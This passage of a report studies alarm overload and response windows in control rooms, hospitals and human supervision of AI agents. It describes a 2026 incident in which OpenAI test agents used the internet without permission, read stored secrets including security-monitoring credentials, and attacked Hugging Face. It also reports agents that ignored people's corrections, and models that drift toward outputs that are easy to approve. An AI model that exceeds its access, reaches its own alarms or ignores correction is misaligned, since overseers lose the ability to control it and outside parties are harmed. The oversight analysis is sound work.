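Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that refineries don't have. Developers may train AI models on users' approvals. If a tired user approves a confident summary without checking it, the summary counts as a success in training. Later models may then produce more summaries that are easy to approve and hard to question, which makes careful oversight harder.

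Anthropic's experiment and the surveys support the claim that people approve requests without reading them closely. The evidence for lasting loss of skill is weaker because it comes largely from other uses of automation and AI, such as writing essays with a chatbot, and doesn't show how months of supervising agents affect skill. Mitchell and colleagues describe the feedback loop as potential. The difference between inattention and skill loss matters in practice because a break might restore a tired supervisor's attention but not a skill she has stopped using.

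Mitchell and colleagues answer three alternative views, including the view that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize while following a plan in progress. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change.

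Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. These users seem to have replaced approving each step with watching and intervening. That may be a better use of their attention, but the records don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

Mitchell and colleagues partly agree that better explanations and activity logs will solve the problem, but point out that a tired person still has to read the explanation, and that a fluent explanation can make her trust a wrong answer. Better tools also don't change working conditions, such as long sessions or targets that reward quick approval.

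The remaining objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such reliability, and that safety rules require oversight now. They also object to relying on human ratings to train systems to be reliable, because the raters may be the same inattentive users. They accept that ratings could play a part if developers also checked their models against measures that don't depend on users' approval, which would weaken this second argument.

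### Oversight saturation

The number of decisions rises further when agents work together. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use the term *oversight saturation* for what happens when too many agents act too fast for people to review their work. Reviewers begin to trust the output too readily, tire of repeated requests, and approve by reflex. They may eventually disengage and lose the knowledge they need to judge the work.

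Saturation is harder to detect than an alarm flood because reviewers who approve everything in two seconds leave no queue. When control-room operators fall behind, unanswered alarms stay on the screen, and Waymo's backlog left cars standing in the street. A manager who looks only at response times would conclude that the reviewers are coping very well. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend tracking how long people spend on each approval and how often they overrule the agents, and planting known errors to see whether anyone catches them.

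Decisions are also harder to understand when several agents are involved, because the reasons for an action may be spread across their messages. Staff can't judge the final request without finding out where its premises came from. The report describes a public experiment in 2025 in which one agent invented a list of 93 contacts and another created an empty file with a matching name. Four agents then searched four days for the list, even though people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Each spent more than eight hours on the search before a person ended it.

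The observers in this case were attentive and prompt, and they diagnosed the error correctly, but telling the agents about it didn't stop the agents. The necessary response was to end the search. Reid and colleagues therefore want reviewers to have the authority to stop agents, withdraw their access and undo their actions.

### The alerts before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during internal tests of the agents' hacking abilities. OpenAI later published a technical report on the incident, which gives most of this timeline:

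| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team notices agents using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Another alert sounds. Responders investigate and take a compromised server offline the same day |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
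| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

Staff investigated the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, so the sequence of events is not evidence that the responders were overloaded. The decision of 27 June looks more like a misjudgment of what the alert meant. Responders correctly traced the activity to a test of hacking ability. Such a test should produce suspicious activity, so they may have found the explanation reassuring, much as security analysts learn to dismiss alerts about legitimate tools. OpenAI does not say why the on-call staff let the test continue.

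Information also failed to reach the people who needed it. The responders on 27 June had noticed that agents were communicating in an unplanned way. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were still unaware of this or its significance in early July. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

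Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the attack. After the alert of 5 July, OpenAI promptly took the server offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found, and kept the tests suspended until 7 July. The events that led to the attack began the next day. The two-day pause gave staff time to repair the server, but they restarted the tests before they understood what the agents were doing.

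OpenAI did not recognize its part in the attack even after the news was public. Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the company contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether it was affected. Four days later, OpenAI asked for help cancelling some Hugging Face credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI then realized the two companies were investigating the same incident.

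Cybersecurity Dive reports that OpenAI now plans to escalate alerts faster and pause certain activity if staff can't quickly determine what an alert means. On 27 June, the test continued because nobody had found a sufficient reason to stop it. Under the new plan, staff would need to explain the alert to keep the activity running, although they could still accept a wrong explanation.

### When the reporting clock starts

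OpenAI told Hugging Face on the same day it linked its agents to the attack, and told the public the next day. But Hugging Face did not hear from OpenAI until nine days after the attack began.

The effect of a legal deadline would therefore depend heavily on the event that starts it. If a three-day deadline ran from the attack on 11 July, it would pass on 14 July, five days before OpenAI detected anything. If it ran from when OpenAI made the link, the company would have until 23 July and would meet it easily. The first rule would penalize a company for harm it didn't know about, although it would also encourage better monitoring. The second would give a company no reason to hurry its investigation. The pipeline rule that starts at "rupture identification" has the same weakness.

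The European Union's AI Act sets no fixed reporting deadline for the most capable general-purpose models. Article 55 requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. This requirement is similar to "as soon as practicable" in the pipeline rule, but has no 30-minute maximum.

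Article 55 may not have covered the main model in the attack. According to The Next Web, the article's duties begin when a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI says the main model was an internal prototype it never intended to release. The attack also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which outside testers could run in a public version of OpenAI's coding agent by 17 July. Article 55 might still cover Sol's part in the attack, depending on how the authorities treat an incident during internal testing.

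If a company doesn't report an incident, the authorities have to learn of it some other way and ask for the evidence. Fifteen US states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to require companies to publish records of what engineers asked their agents to do and what the agents did. These records would help outsiders reconstruct an incident but would not warn anyone in time unless companies released them quickly.

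Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, to reduce risks that technical safeguards can't remove. As Mitchell and colleagues summarize the act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, guard against trusting the system too much, interpret its outputs, intervene and override it. These requirements cover abilities but not response times, and a supervisor who can do all of this while watching one agent might be unable to while watching forty. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to do it.

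### Where the comparison with control rooms holds

Like control-room operators, people who supervise agents can make only one difficult decision at a time, and many of the requests they get turn out not to matter. But three differences between the two jobs change how a response window works.

Many software agents can wait for a reviewer, which is their most helpful difference from industrial plants. A refinery keeps heating while its operator thinks, but a coding agent can usually stop overnight with little harm beyond the delay. A company can therefore make these agents wait by default and let the queue grow. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and pausing low-priority agents when requests exceed it.

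Waiting can do more harm if the agent stops halfway through moving a database or handling an urgent customer request. It also costs money, which is partly why people click through prompts. As OpenAI found between 5 and 7 July, a pause helps only if staff use it to find out what is wrong.

Agents' requests can also coincide more closely than alarms from separate machines usually do. A company may run many copies of one model with the same instructions and tools. If a shared service fails, all the copies may request the same risky workaround at once. The supervisor may need to diagnose the problem only once, but if she approves the first request and applies the same answer to the rest, she repeats any mistake in every copy.

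The refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment gives a rough idea of the difference. Suppose 20 copies request the same dangerous action, and each request has a 13.6% chance of refusal. If 20 people judge them independently, the chance that at least one person refuses is

1 − 0.864²⁰ ≈ 95%

If one person decides for all 20, the chance is 13.6%. If one person judges each request separately, the chance is probably in between, because whatever made her miss the danger in the first request is likely to mislead her again. A refusal by one of the 20 people prevents the harm only if it also stops the other copies, some of which may already have acted.

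The remaining difference is that harm may occur before anyone recognizes an alert. The diesel operator's alarm sounded while she could still save the engine, but OpenAI's alert of 19 July came six days after the attack had ended, so no response to it could have prevented the break-in. According to The Next Web, much of the attack took place within 13 hours. That would be a long time to respond in most control rooms, and staff who had understood the situation at the start might well have had time to intervene.

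Approval prompts and automatic checks, such as auto mode's classifier, avoid this problem because they come before the action. Companies that remove both and rely on alerts sent after the action lose the time when a person could still prevent the harm.

Alerts about agents may also lack the independence that a plant alarm needs to be credited with reducing risk. In the July incident, the agents read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Unlike a pump, an agent with the right credentials might gain access to its own alarm, so its supervisors can't treat the absence of an alert as proof that nothing is wrong.

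## Ways to keep the response within the window

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI planned to change what happens when staff can't explain an alert. Refineries and hospitals have mostly started by reducing the number of alarms, so that people have more time for the rest.

### Removing and suppressing alarms

In an alarm review, engineers record each alarm's cause, the correct action, the consequence of doing nothing and the time available. They remove any alarm that gives the operator nothing to do. According to Chemical Engineering Progress, operators rely more on an alarm system as redundant alarms disappear. The review also gives engineers a list of response windows, which they need in order to find the ones that could overlap.

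A review can't prevent every flood, because one fault may set off many alarms that are each useful on their own. Software can suppress some of them as they arise. IOGP describes several ways to do this, and each can hide something the operator needs:

| Method | Example | What it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Time delay | The alarm sounds only after ten seconds of high pressure | The first ten seconds of a real problem |
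| Severity | "Level very low" replaces "level low" | How quickly the level fell |
| Grouping | Three sensors on one pipe share an alarm | A disagreement that reveals a faulty sensor |
| Event | When a pump stops, the software blocks the low-flow alarm downstream | A leak that also reduces the flow |
| Operating state | Low-temperature alarms are off while a unit is shut down | A unit that is cold for another reason |

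The simplest method is to suppress all low-priority alarms for a set period during a flood. According to Chemical Engineering Progress, this should remove about 80% of alarms if the plant has set its priorities correctly. Milford Haven had not done so, and 87% of the alarms in its system were high priority. If the 275 alarms in the last eleven minutes had the same mix, suppression would still have left the operators with about 239.

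Reducing the number of alarms doesn't necessarily improve operators' performance. For *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000), O'Hara, Brown and colleagues tested six two-person nuclear crews in a full simulator at Halden. Each crew completed 16 trials with different combinations of displays and suppression rules. Removing nuisance alarms cut the total by about 50%, and removing redundant alarms as well brought the reduction to about 75%. The operators preferred the largest reduction, but it made little difference to how well they ran the plant or understood its condition.

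All the crews handled the faults effectively even with every alarm showing, so there was little room for suppression to improve their performance. O'Hara and colleagues also thought the crews had compensated by looking for information elsewhere. The experiment therefore doesn't show that suppression is useless in a poorly designed control room, where crews might have no such alternative.

The operators found no important information missing in any of the 16 scenarios, which is reassuring, but the sample is small. If suppression hid something important in one scenario out of six, a test of 16 scenarios would still have about a 5% chance of finding no such case.

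### What happened when hospitals cut alarms

Medical Xpress (2014) reports that a cardiology unit at Boston Medical Center cut its audible heart-monitor alarms from an average of 12,546 a day to 1,424. The hospital found in its data that some alarms classed as warnings often came before life-threatening heart rhythms, so the unit raised these to "crisis", which requires immediate action. Nurses also adjusted alarm limits for individual patients.

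A hospital that removes alarms must also check whether staff now miss patients who are getting worse. Philips' *Time series evaluation of improvement interventions to reduce alarm notifications* (2026) summarizes a study by Pater and colleagues at a children's hospital. Initial notifications fell from 71 to 22 per monitored bed per day, with no change in emergency team calls or transfers to intensive care. Philips sells patient monitors, so it has an interest in such results. Emergencies are also rare enough that a study could miss a modest increase.

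The Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center in New Hampshire has better results for patients, but they came from a different change. Its surgical and medical wards had relied on spot checks every few hours. From 2007 it introduced continuous monitoring, with limits wide enough to keep alarms rare. Taenzer and Blike (2012), in *Postoperative Monitoring*, give the limits as blood oxygen below 80%, or a heart rate below 50 or above 140. The system paged a nurse only after a reading had been outside its limit for more than 30 seconds, according to Health Data Management's *Pulse Oximetry System Slashes Rescue Events*.

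On the first ward, which was orthopaedic, rescue calls fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 patient days and intensive care transfers from 5.6 to 2.9. This suggests that wide limits and a short delay can leave enough time to help. It can't show what happens when a hospital removes existing alarms, because the improvement came from monitoring patients who had not been monitored before. The other surgical wards also improved, but the medical wards did not. Taenzer and Blike point out that most rescue calls on surgical wards involved breathing problems and that patients there took more opioids, which can slow breathing.

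Staff may not notice a smaller reduction in alarms. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* reports that alarms in an intensive care unit fell from 64,500 to 49,319 after the hospital changed the default settings and trained its nurses. Alarm fatigue did not improve, although only 24 nurses completed both surveys. Adjusting limits for each patient might remove more alarms, but Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018), in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, note that nurses may be too busy, or too tired of alarms, to do it.

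Hospitals can clearly reduce the number of alarms, but there is much less evidence that staff then reach endangered patients sooner. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) reviewed nine studies, which rarely measured what happened to patients. In one, alarms became more frequent after staff adjusted the limits. Another review, *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026), found no proof that combining several remedies works better than using one.

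### Showing the important alarm first

Software can move lesser alarms to a separate list instead of suppressing them. The operators at Halden preferred suppression because the list held little of use, it could distract them, and someone might read it by mistake instead of the main one. But they still wanted to be able to call up the suppressed alarms when checking a diagnosis.

IOGP describes a practice from nuclear plants, which highlight alarms that are unusual for the event under way. Engineers use a simulator to find out which alarms normally follow a major event, such as a reactor shutdown. If 60 alarms always follow a shutdown and 61 appear, the display can highlight the extra one. This helps operators notice a second, unrelated fault, whose alarm a severity ranking might place far down the list. It won't help if the second fault sets off only alarms that the engineers already expected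 from the first event.

The display also has to suit how operators respond to alarms. Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays* reports a trial in which a display's effectiveness depended partly on the operators' response strategy.

Aircraft have three levels of alert. A warning requires immediate action, a caution requires immediate attention and action later, and an advisory may require action later. Many airliners also hold back lesser alerts during part of the takeoff, when a message about a minor fault could lead the crew to brake at high speed and run off the runway. These alerts appear once the aircraft has climbed away.

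Such rules can hide the most important alert. When Air France flight 447 stalled over the Atlantic in 2009, its computers rejected angle-of-attack readings whenever the measured airspeed was below 60 knots. The French investigation bureau, BEA, found that this stopped the stall warning while the aircraft was still stalled. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning returned. All 228 people on board died. The warning had earlier sounded for 54 seconds without prompting the crew to recover, so the rule was not the only problem. But it gave the pilots misleading feedback in a situation its designers had not expected. The prioritizing tools that the NTSB recommended after the 737 MAX crashes would also need testing in unexpected situations.

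### Four defaults at expiry

Even with fewer and better-ranked alarms, some windows will close before anyone responds. The designer has to choose in advance what happens then:

| Default | When it suits | Main danger | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and wait | A pause does little harm | Many stopped machines get in each other's way | A robotaxi at a dark traffic signal |
| Continue | The alarm is probably false and stopping is costly | A true hazard goes on unchecked | A drone that fires unless the operator vetoes it |
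| Pass to another person | Someone else is free and there is time left | The next person is busy too | A hospital alarm that goes to a second nurse |
| Take the safety action automatically | The correct action is clear | A faulty sensor triggers it | A pipeline valve that closes when pressure falls |

As an illustration, suppose a gas company runs its compressors by remote control. When nobody answers a vibration alarm within ten minutes, the software can either stop the compressor or let it run. One in 50 unanswered alarms is true. Running a faulty compressor causes $2 million of damage, while a shutdown costs $10,000 in lost deliveries. If p is the chance that the alarm is true, the company should make stopping the default when

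p × $2,000,000 > $10,000

With p at 2%, the left side is $40,000, so stopping is better. Over 100 unanswered alarms, the company would pay $1 million for shutdowns, 98 of them needless, and avoid $4 million of damage. Stopping is the better default unless fewer than one alarm in 200 is true. If a broken compressor could also kill someone, the company should stop at a much lower probability.

### When many windows close together

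Now suppose that 20 compressors raise the alarm at once and the operator can't reach any of them in time. The network can do without five compressors at the usual cost. Each further shutdown cuts off customers and costs $100,000. With p still at 2%, the company's choices are:

| Default | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Stop all 20 | $1,550,000 |
| Let all 20 run | $800,000 |
| Stop five and let 15 run | $650,000 |

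The default that was best for one compressor is now the worst. To do better, the software has to compare compressors across the whole network and choose the five most likely to have a fault, which a timer on each machine can't do.

The probability that an alarm is true may also change. If lightning has upset the sensors, perhaps only one alarm in 1,000 is true, and the company should let all the compressors run. If the compressors all received the same contaminated oil, perhaps half the alarms are true, and the company should stop all 20 despite the cost to customers. An operator with time for only one question should therefore ask whether the alarms have a common cause.

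Electricity companies faced this problem during a California wildfire in August 2016, when solar plants producing about 1,200 megawatts disconnected or stopped producing power after faults on transmission lines. Many of their inverters, which convert the panels' output for the grid, had misread the grid's frequency. Disconnecting protects a single plant, but if enough plants disconnect together, they can endanger everyone's supply. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the grid, recommended a short delay so that inverters would not disconnect because of a momentary false reading. The robotaxis that stopped on San Francisco's streets also showed how a response meant to protect one machine can cause wider problems when many machines do it together.

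### Windows too short for a person

Some actions should be automatic, and the lognormal curve used earlier gives a rough test of which ones. With a spread of 0.5, a crew with a median response time of two minutes needs a window of about 3.8 minutes to miss no more than one alarm in ten, and 6.4 minutes to miss no more than one in 100. The window also needs to cover any credible delay while the crew handles another alarm.

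The operator in the diesel example had two minutes and forty seconds to respond and took two minutes. If that were the median response time, about 28% of responses would come too late, even with no other alarm. An alarm is therefore a poor safeguard for that engine, and an automatic stop would be better. IOGP concludes from Three Mile Island that "plant safety should not depend on an operator response to an alarm", and suggests connecting critical alarms on drilling rigs to emergency shutdown systems. Automatic systems in German nuclear plants were designed on a similar principle, to control an accident for the first 30 minutes without the operators.

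An automatic stop can still be the wrong default, depending on what else is happening in the plant. When a nuclear plant's diesel generator starts in an emergency, the reactor may depend on it for cooling. US plants therefore commonly bypass most of the automatic trips that would protect the engine, because losing the engine later is better than losing power immediately. During a routine test, nothing depends on the diesel, so the same trips should stop it.

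### Extra staff and escalation

If an operator can respond within the window except when busy with other alarms, adding a second operator may solve the problem. In the queueing example, with four alarms per ten minutes and two minutes of handling for each, one operator misses the ten-minute window for 37% of alarms. Two operators sharing the queue miss it for about 1%, because a new alarm has to wait only when both are busy.

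In a sudden flood, the benefit of a second operator depends on when she arrives. One operator facing six alarms finishes five in ten minutes. A colleague who starts by minute 8 can finish the sixth in time. If she first needs two minutes to understand the situation, she has to arrive by minute 6, which rules out someone on call at home. With twelve alarms, two operators would respond to two of them too late even if both were there from the start. Extra staff therefore have to be nearby, and the plant has to call them at the first sign of a flood.

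Qantas flight 32 happened to have five pilots in the cockpit, two of them there to carry out checks, when an engine of the Airbus A380 broke apart near Singapore in 2010. The crew took about 50 minutes to work through the initial procedures for the messages on their displays, and the aircraft landed safely. They also had time, since the aircraft could still fly.

Hospitals can move staff between wards. Taenzer and Blike note that monitors at every surgical and medical bed let Dartmouth-Hitchcock send a floating team of nurses where they were needed. IOGP advises plants to set staffing levels for upsets and emergencies as well as routine work. The drawback is that the extra staff have little to do on most days, unless they have other work they can drop.

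Escalation passes an unanswered alarm to someone else, and it has to happen while that person still has time to act. In the diesel example, a colleague who also needs two minutes must receive the alarm within forty seconds after it sounds. A rule that escalates after one minute would be too late.

At Johns Hopkins Hospital, high-priority alarms went to pagers. Relias Media's *Bedside alarms reduced up to 74% in some units* reports that alarms were on average 23% shorter on a unit where each nurse carried a pager, and 13% shorter on one where only the nurse in charge did. The two units may have differed in other ways. A shorter alarm is also only indirect evidence of a faster response, because many alarms stop on their own.

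Escalation also adds to the load it is meant to relieve. Suppose 100 alarms each go to one nurse, then to a second and a third if nobody answers. The nurses receive 124 notifications if 20% go unanswered at each step, but 219 if 70% go unanswered because everyone is busy. Lehet, Lopez and colleagues describe software that reduces this duplication by canceling further escalation once someone acknowledges the alarm. But a nurse can acknowledge an alarm in a second without helping the patient, so the software should resume the escalation if the alarm continues.

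### Routing alerts by estimated workload

Conklin and colleagues propose sending a person fewer alerts when she is busier. Their design is for a submarine technician who runs the combat control system and would also watch for intrusions into the vessel's computers. An AI system would investigate each alert and write out its reasoning, but the technician can't read all of it.

Most software that filters alerts considers only how risky each one seems. Conklin and colleagues would also estimate the technician's workload from data the submarine already records, without attaching sensors to her. More than 15 nearby vessels or other tracked contacts would count as a high load, for example, as would three or more manoeuvres in an hour. The software would then choose one of four actions:

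1. handle the alert automatically and log it;
2. ask the technician to check only the riskiest step in the AI's reasoning;
3. ask her to check all of it;
4. send the alert to specialists on shore, if the submarine can communicate.

As the load rises, the software would handle more of the less important alerts automatically. It would separately estimate how exposed the submarine is to attack, which depends on its outside connections. When a submarine with no outside connection is evading a torpedo, the crew is busy but exposure is low, so minor alerts can wait. During a routine radio session, the crew has time and exposure is high, so more alerts should reach the technician. The choice is difficult when load and exposure are both high, and it then depends on the importance of the alert and whether anyone on shore can help.

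Nobody has tested the design. Conklin and colleagues hypothesize that such data can predict when people will review alerts badly, which is the design's central claim. The thresholds are also provisional. The paper is inconsistent about whether the number of alerts should count towards the load. One passage includes it, while a table leaves out alert volume from other systems, partly because an attacker might influence it. If that volume counted, an intruder might set off hundreds of harmless alerts and make the technician appear too busy to see the one that matters.

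Conklin and colleagues warn that the design could encourage rubber-stamping, because a technician who sees the software handle most alerts may stop questioning it. They propose logging every hidden alert and requiring the technician to review a sample regularly. Sampling can show how often the software is wrong, but it is unlikely to catch a particular intrusion. If the technician reviews 5% of the hidden alerts, a dangerous alert among them has a 95% chance of staying hidden until someone audits the log.

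### Testing with several alarms at once

A company can test any of these remedies by running the same fault with and without it. According to IOGP, the nuclear industry uses simulators and records of past upsets to find the groups of alarms that contribute most to overload. Engineers can then measure how long operators take to complete each safety action while all the alarms in a group are sounding. Timing only until the operator acknowledges the alarm would make escalation and paging look more effective than they are.

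The test should also include the night staff, the phone calls they would get, and a case in which nobody responds, so that the default takes effect. A robotaxi company could send its remote assistants several hundred simulated requests in a few minutes while emergency services are also calling.

The number of runs matters as much as their realism. To show with 95% confidence that crews miss fewer than one window in ten, a company needs 29 runs without a miss. To show that they miss fewer than one in 100, it needs about 300. Few companies could put crews through that many runs, but engineers can test an automatic valve hundreds of times, which is another reason to automate an action that must almost never fail.

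### Whether automation only moves the failure

Critics of automation argue that it only moves the failure elsewhere. An automatic system depends on its sensors, the engineers who wrote its rules and the technicians who maintain it. MCAS acted without waiting for a pilot, and a single false reading made it a hazard. Automation can also change how people work together. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission studied new computer-based displays and procedures at a nuclear plant and found that they reduced the crews' workload but changed the crews' structure and communication.

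Supporters of automatic shutdown reply that shifting the risk of error from operators to engineers may be an improvement, because an engineer has months to find a mistake in a shutdown rule, while an operator in an alarm flood has minutes. Separate automatic valves can also close at the same time, so 20 can close as quickly as one.

Whether an automatic system is safer than an operator depends largely on how often it shuts the plant down needlessly, because stopping and restarting a plant is itself dangerous. In the earlier example, the reactor's cooling fails once in ten years. If an operator is the only safeguard and fails a tenth of the time, the reactor has one accident in 100 years. If other alarms raise her failure rate to a third, it has one in 30 years. An automatic system that fails one time in 100 would reduce this to one in 1,000 years, not counting accidents caused by needless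 shutdowns. If the system shuts the plant down needlessly once in five years, and one such shutdown in 100 causes an accident, the total is about one accident in 330 years, still much better than the operator. If it does so twice a year, the total is about one in 48 years, which is worse than an operator with no other alarms.

Engineers can reduce needless shutdowns by using three sensors and requiring at least two to agree before a shutdown. If each sensor has a 1% chance of giving a false reading at any moment, and the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two are wrong is about 0.03%. That protection is weaker when one cause affects all the sensors, as when ice blocked the airspeed probes on Air France flight 447.

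Operators can also undo a correct automatic action. At Three Mile Island, the emergency pumps started automatically and sent water to the reactor. The operators cut back the flow because they believed the cooling system was too full. The automation had responded in time, but the operators still didn't know that coolant was escaping.
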